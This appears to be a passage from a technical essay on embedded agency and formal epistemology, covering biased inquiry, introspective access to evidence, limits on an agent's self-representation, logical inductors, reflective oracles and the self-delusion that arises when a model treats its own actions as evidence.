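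Das uses "bias" more strictly than Salow. For Das, an agent's way of updating is biased towards a claim only if it raises her confidence in every possible case, not just on average. With the wall but no bird call, your posterior would be 1 if you are popular and stay at 0.6 if you aren't, for an average of 0.84. This way of updating is biased in Salow's sense but not in Das's.

Das proves, assuming factivity and positive introspection, that some prior giving every world a positive probability will produce bias in the stricter sense exactly when the inquiry lacks a property called *divergence*. An inquiry has divergence if, whenever the evidence in two worlds leaves the same third world open, there is a world where the agent can rule out neither of the two. The sandalwood example lacks it, because the evidence in both deceptive worlds leaves the genuine wall open, but there is no world where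 she can rule out neither deception. If both senses could fail together, there would be such a world, and in it she would learn nothing and her confidence would not change.

If evidence can be false, a single sense, such as sight, is enough to produce bias. Suppose a person counts as having learned that a wall is red whenever it looks red. When it looks red, her confidence that it is red rises from 0.99 to 1 even if the wall is white, although she always knows exactly what her evidence is. Similarly, the agent in Orseau and Ring's model that treats a counterfeit record as true knows what its record contains, but some of the contents are false.

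### Free information that is worth refusing

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. Das points out that Good considered only inquiries whose possible results do not overlap. Good's theorem does not hold in the sandalwood example.

Suppose the woman must choose between two bets. One pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 0.9925 either way. Before she enters the room, the risky bet is worth 0.99 to her, so she prefers the sure payment. After she has looked and sniffed, the risky bet will seem worth at least 0.995, so she will take it whichever wall she finds. Because she can predict this before she enters, she values waiting to choose at 0.99 and choosing now at 0.9925, so she should choose before she looks.

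Das proves that such a case exists for every way of updating that is biased in the strict sense. The sure payment only has to lie between the agent's prior and the lowest posterior it might reach. In Salow's example, a sure payment of 0.675 would work, and waiting would cost the agent 0.075.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists conditions that Good's theorem requires. One is dynamic consistency, which roughly means that the agent's later choices fit its earlier plans. The woman in Das's example lacks it, since she wants the sure payment now and knows that she will want the risky bet later. But information can still be useful when introspection fails. Das notes that with the red wall alone, where her evidence is true and only one sense can fail, free information is always worth having. So an inquiry that is biased in Salow's sense can still be useful.

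### Salow's equivalence

Salow calls the combination of positive and negative introspection the *access principle*. He first argues informally that attempts to bias an inquiry are self-defeating, then shows that, within a Bayesian model, the access principle holds if and only if biased inquiry is impossible.

One half of the argument shows that access prevents bias. Let $E^+_j$ be one of the bodies of evidence the agent might have at the end of the inquiry. If its evidence is true and it has access to that evidence, then "my evidence is $E^+_j$" and $E^+_j$ itself hold in exactly the same worlds. The possible bodies of evidence then form separate cells, and the ordinary law of total probability gives

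$$\sum_j P(E^+ = E^+_j)\,P(H \mid E^+_j) = P(H)$$

where $E^+ = E^+_j$ is the claim that the agent's later evidence is $E^+_j$. The agent must be certain in advance that access will hold, that its evidence will be true and that it won't lose any information. Salow also assumes that there are finitely many possible bodies of evidence, that the agent knows how strongly each supports $H$, that it has worked out every logical consequence of what it knows, and that it won't think of new possibilities along the way.

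The other half is less direct, because a failure of access does not always produce bias. An agent that is certain to learn nothing cannot have a biased inquiry, even if its access fails. But Salow shows how to turn any failure of access into an opportunity for bias. If access fails while evidence is true, the relation "my evidence here doesn't rule out that world" either holds in only one direction between two worlds, or holds from a first world to a second and from the second to a third but not from the first to the third. The wall under the lamp is a one-way case.

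His example of the other case is an unmarked clock, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The hand can point to any minute, but you can judge its position only to within one minute. Your friend sets the hand to 53 if you are popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. If the hand is at 53, you can't rule out any of the three positions, so your probability of being popular stays at 0.6. If it is at 52 you can rule out 54, and if it is at 54 you can rule out 52, so in both cases your probability rises to 0.75. Your average probability after looking is therefore 0.66, and it rises only when you are unpopular.

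An agent could deliberately set up either case by narrowing its possibilities to these two or three worlds and arranging for its preferred claim to be true in the right one. Salow finds it obvious that nobody could boost their self-esteem with a lamp or a clock, and concludes that the access principle is true. Das starts from similar cases but concludes that if perception provides evidence about the world and Bayes' rule is correct, then biased inquiries are possible and free information must sometimes be refused. They disagree about which premise to give up, so the mathematics doesn't settle the dispute.

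Salow designed the combined wall and bird call so that anyone who knows the set-up knows it will provide evidence of her popularity whatever happens. It would therefore be unreasonable of her not to become more confident that she is popular. This is meant to rule out the reply that people's beliefs would not change in response to evidence they can't tell they have.

### Keeping the access principle

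The most direct way to avoid bias is to say that looking at the wall teaches the woman only that it *appears* red. She learns the same thing in all three worlds of Das's example, so her probability stays at 0.99. For the clock, Salow suggests that her evidence is her best guess about the hand's position. If the hand is at 52, she may guess 51. She knows that she is never off by more than a minute, so this guess rules out 53 and reveals that she is unpopular.

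Gallow describes a similar defence with three cups and a ball. You may manage to peek under one cup, but you don't know in advance which. You might learn that the ball isn't under cup 1, or that it isn't under cup 2. Both are true if the ball is under cup 3, so the possible results overlap. A defender of access can reply that you would also learn how your own probabilities had changed. Including this removes the overlap, because you can't have updated on both results.

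Das has two objections to confining evidence to appearances. The first is that people can misjudge even their own sensations, as when someone expecting scalding water briefly takes ice-cold water to be hot. Two sensations that could be misjudged independently would recreate the sandalwood example. The second concerns an infant seeing a hand for the first time. If her evidence is only an appearance, she can be confident that something is there only if she already considered illusions unlikely, and it is unclear what reason she could have had for this before any experience.

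### Changing the updating rule

An agent whose total evidence is $e$ could condition on "my total evidence is $e$" instead of on $e$ itself. No two claims of this form can be true at once, even if the pieces of evidence overlap. In the sandalwood example, the posteriors become 1, 0 and 0, and the average returns to 0.99.

Das thinks this rule makes the woman ignore evidence. When the wall is white, she has ruled out one way in which "red and sandalwood" could be false and no way in which it could be true. This should support the claim, but the rule requires her to reject it completely. Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, argues that the rule would be best for a mind that responded perfectly to its evidence, but that someone who can't tell a white wall from a red one can't reliably do one thing when it is white and another when it is red. Gallow therefore looks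 for the most accurate rule that such an agent could follow, and proposes one that agrees with ordinary updating whenever access holds.

In a talk to the Jowett Society (2018), Das argued that a way of updating is safe from Dutch books over time exactly when the agent is certain what its evidence is and cannot carry out a biased inquiry. An agent that cannot tell what its evidence is and updates by Bayes' rule may violate either condition, which would expose it to a guaranteed loss.

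### Failures that nobody can suspect in themselves

In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow argues that the access principle does fail, but that rational agents can never suspect that it is failing for them.

He starts from an oddity in the case of the red lamp. Suppose the wall is white and its appearance supports "it is red" to degree 0.9. The woman knows that if the wall were red, her evidence would support "it is red" to degree 1. She therefore estimates this support at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99. She ought to be 0.9 confident that the wall is red, but she estimates that she ought to be 0.99 confident, which seems irrational.

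Salow's solution makes what counts as evidence depend on which errors a person takes seriously. If she takes seriously the possibility that a lamp is making the wall look red, a glance isn't enough to make "the wall is red" part of her evidence. She knows that she hasn't checked the lighting, so she can tell what her evidence is, and access holds. If she doesn't take that possibility seriously, she believes that the wall is red. If she is wrong, her belief doesn't match her evidence, and access fails without her suspecting it. Access therefore fails only for people whose beliefs are already mistaken in this way.

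The theory implies that a coherent person must believe that she has access to her own evidence now, although she knows that other people often lack such access and remembers lacking it herself. Salow admits that this sounds incredible. He compares it to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but knows that books always contain mistakes. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) proves a related result about knowledge. After learning something new, the agent in its model can know that it did not know everything before, but it still cannot know whether it knows everything now.

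Salow suspects that his solution also works for inquiries that take place over time, but he doesn't argue for this. If he is right, an agent could not plan to exploit the wall and the bird call, because she would have to take seriously the possibility that one of them might fool her. An observer could still see her confidence drift upwards. She might then be deluded, but she would not have deceived herself, because she had not planned the drift.

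### Coarse and inaccurate self-representations

These philosophers write about people, so applying their results to AIXI and other artificial agents is an inference. AIXI's evidence is its history. Two different histories of the same length are incompatible, so the histories of a given length divide the possible worlds into separate cells, and AIXI conditions on exactly the history it has. By definition, it always has access to what its camera recorded, even though it can't tell a red wall from a white one under a red lamp.

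Das's objection about the infant also has an answer in AIXI's case. Before AIXI has seen anything, its prior gives less weight to worlds with hidden lamps if describing the lamps takes extra bits. It is less clear whether this is a good reason to discount those worlds, because the number of bits depends on the choice of universal machine.

An embedded agent may be too small to keep its whole history and have to rely on a summary. This need not cause bias. If the agent knows how it makes the summary, each possible summary corresponds to a separate, non-overlapping group of histories. The agent loses information, but its expected posterior, calculated before the inquiry begins, still equals its prior.

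The lever from the earlier example shows the difference between a coarse record and a misread one. The agent gives a weight of 0.2 to Steady, the hypothesis that the lever always pays, and 0.8 to Coin, the hypothesis that it pays half the time. The agent will pull the lever twice. In the table, a good record contains no unpaid pull, and any other record reduces the weight of Steady to zero.

| What the agent keeps | Chance of a good record | Weight of Steady after a good record | Average weight of Steady |
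|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Only the last result, and it knows this | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Only the last result, which it takes to mean that both pulls had that result | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A self-representation is coarse if it gives several different states or histories the same description, and inaccurate if its description doesn't fit. The agent in the middle row knows less than the one above it, but its average is unchanged. The agent in the last row stores the same record as the middle one and applies Bayes' rule just as correctly, but it becomes biased because it is wrong about what the record means.

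As with planned forgetting, the coarse record is unbiased only from the point of view of an agent that hasn't started pulling. If the first pull doesn't pay, the agent knows that the lever is Coin, but a second pull that pays would erase this knowledge. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) considers agents whose evidence deteriorates over time and argues that they should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even if their present evidence no longer does. Otherwise they could manipulate their evidence to become more confident of things they would like to be true. On this view, the agent at the lever should store its conclusion that the lever is Coin along with the latest result.

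An agent may also not know how its summary was produced. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) studies people who receive information without knowing what process produced it. Bayes' rule is then undefined, because they have no probabilities for receiving that information in different worlds. If they are free to assume any process, they can make almost any change of belief look Bayesian. A summary is therefore of little use to an embedded agent without some account of how the agent made it.

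Das's example needs a more unusual kind of ignorance, because the woman gains confidence in every case only if she cannot read her own probabilities precisely. Her posterior is 1 if the wall is genuine and 0.995 if it isn't. If she could tell that it was 0.995, she would infer that something had fooled one of her senses and conclude that the wall was not red sandalwood. Schwarz makes a similar point about the red lamp. Most people would be equally certain that the wall was red with or without the lamp, in which case their beliefs do not reliably follow their evidence. Anyone who insists that their beliefs do follow it must accept that they don't know what they believe.

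A program's designers could let it inspect every probability it stores, or they could hide the part that updates probabilities from the part that plans. A program that could inspect its probabilities could detect the difference between 1 and 0.995 and correct for it. If the updating part were hidden, the program would have no accurate view of its own beliefs, so it could choose inquiries that reliably raised its confidence even though it forgot nothing and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

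## How accurately can an agent represent itself?

A program that can inspect every probability it stores avoids the errors that come from hidden beliefs. But if a common argument about embedded agents is right, it still could not keep a complete record of itself. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* summarizes the argument: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The agent is part of the world, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent.

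### The argument from size

Suppose an agent's memory holds 100 bits, of which 90 store a description of the whole memory and the other 10 do everything else. The memory has $2^{100}$ possible states but only $2^{90}$ possible descriptions. Each description therefore occurs in 1,024 different states, and it can be exactly right in at most one of them. If all states are equally likely, the description is exactly right at most 0.1% of the time. Extra memory does not raise this limit if 10 bits are still left over, as in a 200-bit memory that uses 190 bits for the description.

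A part can reproduce the whole only when the whole has infinitely many parts. For example, some fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, and the even numbers can be paired off with all the whole numbers. In a finite memory, any part has fewer cells than the whole, so a series of copies within copies has to stop.

Compression is a better reply. A few words can exactly describe a memory that contains a billion zeros, and a program can do something similar with its own code. Consider this instruction:

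> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. Programmers call a program that does this a quine, and the same technique lets other programs obtain a complete copy of their own code. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses it to build a program that makes queries about itself.

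Compression is less useful for what an agent has learned. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter than themselves, because there are too few short descriptions. An agent whose memory is full of records of coin tosses or camera noise has no room for a second copy of that memory. It therefore can't have a complete and separate picture of itself at a single moment, though it rarely needs a second copy because it can look up any entry in the original.

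Even an agent with a perfect copy of its code may not know what it will do. MIRI points out that an agent smaller than its world could know the exact laws of physics and the initial conditions but still be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply is called *logical uncertainty*. An agent could run its own program to find out what it will decide an hour from now, but without a shortcut this would also take an hour. The agent also can't tell from the code whether the hardware will follow it. The cleaning robot could not have learned from a copy of its code that radiation was about to make it knock over a barrel.

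The argument from size shows that a finite agent must leave things out of its picture of itself, but not that it must believe anything false about what it leaves out.

### Describing an agent by its goals or habits

People can describe a table without mentioning its atoms. MIRI calls such descriptions high-level models and argues that any agent smaller than its world will need them. An agent could perhaps describe itself in the same way, by its goals or habits instead of its parts, but this is an inference, since MIRI's examples are ordinary objects.

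Suppose the agent with the lever and the button has only ever played six-step rounds. It could describe itself by a habit: "I pull the lever, and switch to the button if a pull gives no reward." This leaves out how the agent works, but it predicts every move in a six-step round. The agent could also describe itself by a goal: "I do whatever I expect to earn the most reward." Predicting a move from the goal takes more calculation, but the prediction also holds in new situations. In a one-step round, for example, the agent will press the button, as the goal implies, while the habit wrongly predicts the lever.

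The cleaning robot has the opposite problem. Its goal implies that it will clean the room, but half the time it knocks over a barrel instead. A description based on a record of what its arm did would have been more accurate. An agent could keep both descriptions and compare them. MIRI notes that models at different levels may contradict each other, either harmlessly, because high-level models are approximations, or because one of them needs revising. For the robot, such a contradiction would have been the first sign that something was interfering with its actions.

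High-level self-models may predict well and still be wrong about causes. MIRI explains that an agent can use Bayes' rule even if none of its hypotheses is exactly true, and that it will then predict almost as well as the best of them. If the loss on each prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability the agent gave to what happened, and the best hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the agent's total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than ten bits. But this guarantee doesn't cover the agent's beliefs about hidden quantities or causes. The agent with the dogmatic prior, which presses the button forever because it expects the lever to lead to hell, could correctly predict that it will press the button again but attribute this to a fondness for buttons. As long as it kept pressing, its behaviour would never contradict that explanation.

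An embedded agent must also connect its description of itself to an object in the world. MIRI suggests that the agent might store what it knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that links the two, though MIRI is unsure whether this is the right structure. An error in the bridging hypothesis could be serious even if everything else were accurate. For example, an agent in a laboratory with two identical computers might know its own goals and the wiring of both machines but be wrong about which one it runs on, and so protect the wrong computer from the anvil.

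### A sentence about the agent's own probability

Some obstacles to accurate self-representation would remain even if an agent had more memory. MIRI imagines someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be accurate, however detailed it is. An agent's beliefs about itself can similarly change what they describe, because they are part of the world they describe.

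The simplest example is a sentence about the agent's own belief. Call it $L$:

> My probability for $L$ is below one half.

If the agent gives $L$ a probability below one half, $L$ is true. Otherwise it is false. Now suppose the agent knows exactly what probability it gives $L$ and can draw the obvious conclusion:

| The agent's probability for $L$ | $L$ is then | Probability it should give $L$, knowing this |
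|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | 1 |
| 0.3 | True | 1 |
| 0.5 | False | 0 |
| 0.9 | False | 0 |
| 1 | False | 0 |

The number in the last column never matches the number in the first. Adding rows would not help, because the last column can contain only 0 or 1, and a 0 in the first column gives 1 in the last, while a 1 gives 0. An agent that starts at 0.3 and corrects itself will move to 1, then to 0, and keep alternating. No report of its own probability for $L$ can be exact, correct and stable.

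In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks you about the claim "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at exactly ten tomorrow morning". If you become very confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to think it false, and if you become confident that it is false, you have a reason to think it true.

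More time to think would not help, because the contradiction does not come from anything the agent has failed to work out. AIXI avoids it only because its hypotheses are about percepts and nothing in its environment can read its probabilities. An embedded agent has to give something up, and although it could refuse to give $L$ a probability or reason inconsistently, it loses least by giving up exact knowledge of its own probability. Suppose its probability for $L$ is very close to one half, and it can't tell whether the exact figure is just below one half or not. If it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it should give $L$ a probability of one half, which is what it already does.

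### Logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues designed a reasoner that deals with such sentences in roughly this way. They wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect Bayesian must be equally certain of both. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7.

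Their *logical inductor* gives probabilities to sentences and revises them day after day, while a slower process produces proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.6 means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 60 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. ("Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

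They also give an algorithm that meets this standard. On day $n$ it combines many trading programs, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which that day's trades could earn the trader at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The total profit over all days is then less than a dollar. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if every trader changes its orders gradually as prices change.

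The *introspection theorem* describes how well a logical inductor knows its own beliefs. Let $P_n$ be its probabilities on day $n$, and let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write out. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be probabilities that such a program can calculate, in a continuous way, from the prices so far. Then for any efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions $\delta_n$ that shrinks to zero, there is a sequence of positive fractions $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that for every $n$:

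- if $P_n(\phi_n)$ lies strictly between $a_n + \delta_n$ and $b_n - \delta_n$, then $P_n(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\phi_n) < b_n\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$;
- if $P_n(\phi_n)$ does not lie strictly between $a_n - \delta_n$ and $b_n + \delta_n$, then $P_n(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\phi_n) < b_n\text{”}) < \varepsilon_n$.

For example, suppose that on day $n$ the limits are 0.5 and 0.7 and $\delta_n$ is 0.01. If the inductor assigns a sentence probability 0.6, it will be nearly certain that this probability lies between the limits, and if it assigns 0.8, it will be nearly certain that the probability lies outside them. If it assigns 0.505, the theorem guarantees nothing, because 0.505 is within $\delta_n$ of a limit. The theorem's two parts resemble positive and negative introspection, but they concern the agent's beliefs instead of its evidence and allow a margin of error.

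The margin lets the inductor handle $L$. Because the inductor's probabilities change from day to day, Garrabrant and colleagues use a new sentence each day, which is true if and only if the inductor gives it a probability below $p$ that day. They prove that the inductor's probability for these sentences tends to $p$. For $L$, where $p$ is one half, a trader would buy the share at any price clearly below 50 cents, because it would then pay $1, and sell it at any price clearly above. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Anyone with enough computing power can check afterwards, and if the price was 49.99 cents, the sentence was true.

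### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor also has beliefs about what it will believe later. Let $f(n)$ be a later day that the inductor can work out quickly enough, and let $E_n$ be the value it expects on day $n$. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx_n E_n\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\bigr)$$

where $\approx_n$ means that the difference tends to zero as $n$ grows. This is the earlier theorem about expected posteriors, extended to a reasoner that changes its mind by thinking as well as by observing. Salow left open whether someone could bias an inquiry that involves only thinking. The result suggests that a logical inductor cannot expect its thinking to push its beliefs in a chosen direction, at least in the long run. But this does not fully answer Salow's question, because a logical inductor doesn't choose what to think about, and a person who wanted a certain conclusion could.

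The *self-trust theorem* goes further. Let $p_n$ be rational probabilities calculated from the prices in the same way as $a_n$ and $b_n$, let $\delta_n$ be any efficiently computable sequence of positive fractions, and let $\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)$ be 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$E_n\Bigl(\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n\bigr)\Bigr) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\cdot E_n\Bigl(\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\bigl(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n\bigr)\Bigr)$$

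Here $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}$ is 0 if the later probability is $p_n$ or less, rises steadily to 1 as the probability goes from $p_n$ to $p_n + \delta_n$, and is 1 above that. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means "at least, apart from a shortfall that tends to zero". Roughly, the inductor's current probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95.

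The theorem resembles van Fraassen's principle of reflection, but has an exception the principle lacks. Take the sentence "on day $f(n)$ my probability for this sentence will be below one half". Supposing the later probability is exactly one half, the sentence is false, so the earlier self should give it a probability near zero instead of deferring. If the earlier self knows only that the later probability will be extremely close to one half, it should give the sentence a probability of about one half. Because the switch is gradual, the theorem never requires the earlier self to defer at an exact figure.

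These guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the errors may shrink very slowly, and that it is hard to tell whether the inductor has worked out how its beliefs about a particular sentence are related on a particular day. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The theorems also assume that the later self runs the same algorithm undisturbed, so they give no reason to trust a later self whose memory someone has altered.

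### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle itself. Each question consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Leike and colleagues define the oracle $O$ by two conditions:

- if $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, then $O$ answers 1;
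- if $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, then $O$ answers 0.

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1 and outputs 1 if the oracle answers 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making $q$ equal to 0. The only consistent value is therefore exactly $q = 1/2$, which the logical inductor's probability for $L$ only approaches.

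Leike and colleagues describe a procedure that finds, in the limit, an oracle that answers every such question consistently. It lists all possible questions and assigns rough answers to the first one, then the first two, and so on, making the answers more precise each time. At every stage, it runs the programs for a limited time to check that the answers don't contradict the programs' behavior. If it can't extend its answers consistently, it goes back and tries others. Every answer converges, but nobody can tell how close it is to its final value. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright, since another program could then work out the oracle's prediction of its behavior and do the opposite.

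AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers, but the oracle removes this obstacle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* replaces AIXI's hypotheses with all environments that a program could generate using a fixed reflective oracle. The weighted average of these environments is in the set, because a program with the oracle can compute it. The set also includes environments that contain agents who plan optimally using such an average. An agent of this kind can therefore give some probability to a world that contains an exact copy of itself, and game theorists say that its prior contains a *grain of truth*.

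If a program may never produce an output, the oracle also divides the missing probability among the possible outputs. As a result, none of the resulting environments has the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpret as death.

The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer asked for a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, conclude that the 2016 work did not state or prove its solution to this problem fully correctly. The 2016 work concentrated on agents that don't know which game they are playing, which need Thompson sampling to learn to play well. Wyeth and colleagues also prove that ordinary Bayesian agents who repeatedly play a known game come to behave almost as if each were playing a best response to the others.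 In matching pennies, if the agents care little about later rounds, this means choosing heads or tails almost at random. The researchers also extend the oracles from two symbols to any finite number, prove that these too can be found in the limit, and apply them to an agent that is unsure of its own strategy.

Reflective oracles are limited as models of real self-knowledge. MIRI notes that agents with a reflective oracle still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues call it a critical assumption that all the agents use the same oracle. It also follows from the definitions in the 2016 work that the agent is still dualistic, like AIXI. It can believe that the world contains a perfect copy of itself, but it can't express the belief that this copy is making its choices.

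### Can an agent believe that it is reliably wrong?

An agent may have good evidence that its reasoning is faulty. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that a rational agent cannot hold a view on a claim while believing that it is reliably wrong about that claim.

A version of the argument for a single claim $H$ is short. Suppose the agent's probability for $H$ is $x$, which is greater than one half, and the agent knows that it leans towards $H$. It is then wrong about $H$ exactly if $H$ is false, so

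$$P(\text{I am wrong about } H) = P(\text{not } H) = 1 - x < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An agent that is 90% confident of $H$ must assign a 10% probability to being wrong. It can expect to be wrong more often than right only if it doesn't know which answer it considers more likely or its probabilities don't add up. If it gives each of a hundred claims a probability of 0.9, it should expect about ten of them to be false. For any hundred claims it thinks more likely true than false, it should expect fewer than fifty errors, even though all of them may in fact be false.

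The argument still allows an agent to believe that someone else is reliably wrong, or that it was once reliably wrong itself. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that can't inspect the part of itself where its beliefs are stored. Such an agent could consistently think, "Whatever I believe about this lever, it's probably false."

Suppose an agent has a module that classifies a lever as Coin or Steady, two possibilities the agent otherwise considers equally likely. The module outputs Steady. The agent thinks the module is right 90% of the time, so it gives Steady a probability of 0.9. A technician then tells the agent that a fault makes the module wrong 80% of the time. If the agent fully believes the technician, it should lower its probability for Steady to 0.2. It now considers Coin more likely, and it can trust this conclusion because the fault affects only the module. If the agent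 instead gives the technician's report a 0.3 probability of being true, its probability for Steady should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The case is harder if a technician says that the agent's *final* opinion, after any correction, is wrong 80% of the time. If the agent switches from Steady to Coin, the warning applies to Coin as well, so the agent has the same trouble as with $L$. If it believes the warning, it can only suspend judgement. At a probability of one half it leans neither way, and the warning no longer applies.

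The agent cannot consistently hold a firm opinion while believing that the opinion is probably wrong, but it could resolve the conflict by giving up either one. It could also decide that the technician is mistaken, on the grounds that the lever is obviously Steady. This would be reasonable if it had much better evidence about the lever than about the technician. But if its only evidence for Steady is the module's verdict, it would be using the verdict to defend the module. It would do better to judge the technician's reliability first, without relying on the disputed verdict, and then work out how far to trust the module.

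### Which errors about oneself can an agent avoid?

Size and self-reference limit an agent's self-knowledge, but they force little false belief on it. A finite agent must leave details out of any separate description of itself, but it can know that it has left them out. An embedded agent that reasons consistently must be unsure of its exact probability for a sentence like $L$. This uncertainty is not a delusion, because the agent can check the answer afterwards and accept it. It also gives the agent little opportunity to deceive itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, among sentences like these, the average gap between the inductor's probabilities and the truth keeps returning to near zero. An agent could make itself 99% confident of such a sentence by setting $p$ to 0.99, but the share of such sentences that are true would then keep returning to about 99%.

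More computation reduces an agent's errors about what its own program will do and what its beliefs imply. A logical inductor's errors about its present and future probabilities also shrink towards zero, but no theorem guarantees how small they will be by the time a physical agent has to act. An agent cannot use more computation to learn a fact it never recorded, or to find out which of two identical computers it is running on if both would give it the same percepts.

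The remaining errors come from bad design, not from an agent's size or from self-reference. A badly designed agent may misinterpret its own summaries, treat a partial self-model as complete, use a module's own outputs to decide whether the module works, or keep predicting its behaviour from its goals when its record shows that it does something else. Even an agent too small to contain a full description of itself can record what it has done.

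## What happens when an agent treats its own actions as evidence?

AIXI learns nothing from the mere fact that it took an action, because its hypotheses take actions as input and predict only the percepts that follow. An embedded agent's actions are events in the world, so a natural way to embed AIXI is to have it predict actions and percepts together as one sequence. Wyeth recalls convincing himself that this was a brilliant solution when he began working with Hutter. He now says it can be done but makes a worse theory of intelligence.

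Under joint prediction, each hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability to the agent's next action as well as to its next percept. When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weight of $\nu$ changes before any percept arrives:

$$w(\nu\mid ha) = w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(a\mid h)}{\xi(a\mid h)}$$

Here $\xi(a\mid h)$ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the hypotheses assigned to the action, so a hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the action a higher probability than this average. This violates the last assumption of the theorem about expected posteriors, which is that the agent's choice provides no evidence about the hypothesis.

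Learning from one's own actions is often reasonable, as when someone who takes up smoking learns something about her future health. But an agent that is wrong about why it acted will draw false conclusions from its actions.

### The expert and the two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the danger with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which one does and always opens it. A model is trained on recordings of many rounds, which show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

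The model then has to play in the expert's place. It picks a box at random, say box 1. In every round it has studied, the player opened box 1 only when the prize was there. If the model reads its own act in the same way, it concludes that

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{opens 1}) = \frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0} = 1$$

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although it is there only half the time. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had opened that box. Its data were accurate and it applied Bayes' rule correctly, but it treated its own choice as that of a player who knows where the prize is. More recordings would not help, since they would only confirm that a player who opens box 1 finds the prize.

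Ortega and colleagues avoid the error by treating the model's own act as an *intervention*, a change from outside that carries no information about the causes that usually produce the act. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the box that the model opens and $o$ what it finds. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

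where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling" and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the act as an intervention. The second line leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have opened that box. Opening box 1 then leaves the probability of a prize at one half, and the model learns only from what it finds inside.

To predict the effect of an intervention, the model has to know what causes what. If a host waited for the model to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the model would be right to be certain, after opening box 1, that the prize was there. If the model could see the prize before choosing, both formulas would give the same answer. The delusion arises only when a hidden cause, such as the expert's knowledge, links the expert's choice to the result.

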